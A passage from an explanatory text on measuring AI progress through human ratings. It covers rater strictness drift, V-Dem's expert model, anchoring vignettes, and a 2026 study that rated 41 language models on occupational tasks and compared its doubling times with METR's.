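Rater B is one point stricter on the system both raters scored, so the analyst adds a point to B's other rating. The adjusted scores rise by three points over the period, compared with two for the raw averages. The adjustment assumes that B is stricter by the same amount every year and at every level of quality. Here it also depends on a single shared case, so one careless rating would distort every later adjusted score. A real study would need many shared cases, and errors would still build up with each new link in a long series.

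Political scientists use a more elaborate version. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, has several thousand experts rate features of political systems, such as the freedom of the press. One expert's "somewhat free" may be another's "mostly free". V-Dem's statistical model therefore gives each expert a personal set of cut-offs between levels:

perceived quality = true quality + the expert's error
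reported level = number of the expert's own cut-offs that the perceived quality exceeds

The model estimates the true qualities, the cut-offs and each expert's reliability together, giving less weight to experts whose ratings often depart from the pattern. If each expert rated only one country, nobody could tell a strict expert from a badly governed country, so V-Dem has some experts rate several countries.

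If all the experts become stricter together, the model's estimates can show a decline that didn't happen. In 2024 Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that something like this might explain part of the reported worldwide decline in democracy, since more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little change. V-Dem researchers disputed their argument. A shared shift seems even more likely in ratings of AI, because everyone sees the tools improve. An answer that impressed people in 2023 may look mediocre to the same people in 2026, and their ratings would then understate progress.

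Anchoring vignettes correct for shared shifts. A vignette is a fixed example that everybody rates along with the real cases. (The name is unrelated to the anchoring bias described earlier.) Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004 with a survey about political influence. Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did. The order reversed when the researchers adjusted for different standards using each person's ratings of the same fictional citizens.

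For AI, the fixed examples could be saved outputs. Suppose a panel gives the best current system an average rating of 6.0 one year and its successor 6.2 the next. In both years the panel also rates the same outputs saved from 2023, and their average falls from 5.0 to 4.4. The outputs haven't changed, so the panel has become stricter by 0.6 points, and the adjusted improvement is 0.8 instead of 0.2.

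This correction works only if raters apply the same standard to the saved outputs as to the new ones and understand the saved outputs in the same way every year. Raters who recognize old outputs might mark them down for their age, which would exaggerate the improvement. Standards might also shift more at one end of the scale than at the other, so a panel should rate poor, middling and good saved outputs. The correction makes the trend noisier because it adds random error from the ratings of the saved outputs.

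Vignettes could also help with forecasts that rest on a definition. LEAP's AGI question depends on whether most panelists will one day agree that AGI exists. The researchers could describe the same ten hypothetical systems in every wave and ask which would count as AGI. If the panel accepted more of them each year, its standard would be loosening, which would partly explain any shift toward earlier dates for AGI.

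### One scale for 41 models

Researchers with access to older AI models can avoid much of this by comparing models of different ages within one study. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) compared 41 language models this way, using more than 60,000 ratings by people with experience of the relevant work.

The team started from O*NET's list of occupational tasks and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. For each of 6,648 tasks, it collected up to two examples, 12,078 in all, and dropped any that workers found unrealistic. Five of the 41 models answered each example. Workers then rated each answer from 1 to 9 based on how a hypothetical manager would see it. Scores of 1 to 3 meant the answer was not useful, and scores of 4 to 6 meant it needed editing. A 7 meant it was just good enough to use unedited,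 an 8 meant it matched an average worker, and a 9 meant it was better. The workers also estimated how long the task would take a person.

Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7. To measure progress, Mertens and colleagues took the best models from each period and fitted a curve:

log-odds of success = α + δ × release date + β × log₁₀(task duration)

The coefficient δ measures how much newer models improve, and β measures how much harder longer tasks are. For tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours, the success rate rose from about 60% for models from the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% for those from the third quarter of 2025. The annual gain was 7.9 to 10 percentage points, depending on task length. Frontier models from 2025 were better than those from 2023–24 by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

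Because the trend depends on release dates, strict raters affect it much less than they affect the level. Suppose every rater had been stricter, so that a model with a 60% success rate scored 50% instead. A year's improvement at the estimated pace would then raise the success rate from 50% to about 59%, instead of from 60% to 68%. The annual gain would change by less than one percentage point.

The choice of tasks can also distort comparisons between years. Success rates ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks that involve text. If one year's survey had contained mostly legal tasks and the next mostly repair tasks, the average could have risen by almost 20 points even if the models had not improved. The formula for stayers, entrants and leavers applies to tasks as well as people. Drawing all the models' examples from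 one pool avoids the problem if old and new models get a similar mix of tasks.

The comparison also depends on the raters. Strict workers must not have rated more of the old models' answers than of the new models', and workers' standards must not have changed during the survey. Workers should also be equally good at spotting mistakes in old and new answers. If newer models make subtler errors, raters may miss more of them, and the trend will look too steep. With 12,078 examples and five answers to each, there was only about one rating per answer. Averages over thousands of answers can still be precise, but the study can't show how often two workers would have agreed about the same answer.

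The speed of progress also depends on how the analyst expresses it.

| Minimum score | Share of all answers | Time for the failure rate to halve | Doubling time of task length | Projected success in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (sufficient) | 60% | 2.2–2.8 years | 2.7 months | 88–97% |
| 8 (average worker) | 49.7% | 2.3–3.1 years | 2.4 months | 85–96% |
| 9 (superior) | 27% | 3.2–4.5 years | 1.6 months | 78–91% |

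By doubling times, progress was fastest at the highest standard, but by failure rates it was slowest there. The doubling time is misleading because the curve is so flat. A task ten times as long lowers the success rate by only about 6.6 points, so a slight improvement in a model offsets a huge increase in length. The relationship is:

doubling time = |β| × log₁₀(2) ÷ δ

The slope is four times as steep in METR's data (−1.08 compared with −0.27). With METR's slope, the same improvement in success rates would give a doubling time of about 11 months instead of 2.7. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates, and their doubling time of 2.7 months is not directly comparable with METR's four months.

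Errors in the workers' time estimates could partly explain the flat slope, because random errors in task length make any link with length look weaker. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR, which they consider implausible. METR's own estimates were within a factor of four about 80% of the time, which supports that judgment. Smaller errors could still affect the doubling time, which would be 5.4 months if the true slope were twice as steep. The trend in success rates would hardly change.

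Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work is a more important cause. METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, whereas many in their own study are open-ended. Every task in their study also had to fit into a self-contained prompt, with an answer of at most 700 words. This leaves out much of what makes long projects hard, such as finding information, working with files and dealing with other people. Writing a 700-word answer to a task that would take a person a week may be easier than carrying out the task.

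The projections for 2030 take a trend measured over about 15 months and extend it by more than four years. They assume that log-odds keep rising at the same rate, and Mertens and colleagues regard them as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. Another functional form gave similar results, but neither can show whether the pace will last.

Checking the projections will require new ratings, probably from different workers with higher expectations. The team could mix saved answers from 2024 and 2025 into the new survey without labeling them. If the old answers scored lower than before, the difference would measure how much stricter the raters had become. As more answers reach 7, the team will also need to use the higher thresholds. Once most answers score 9, this scale will no longer register improvement.
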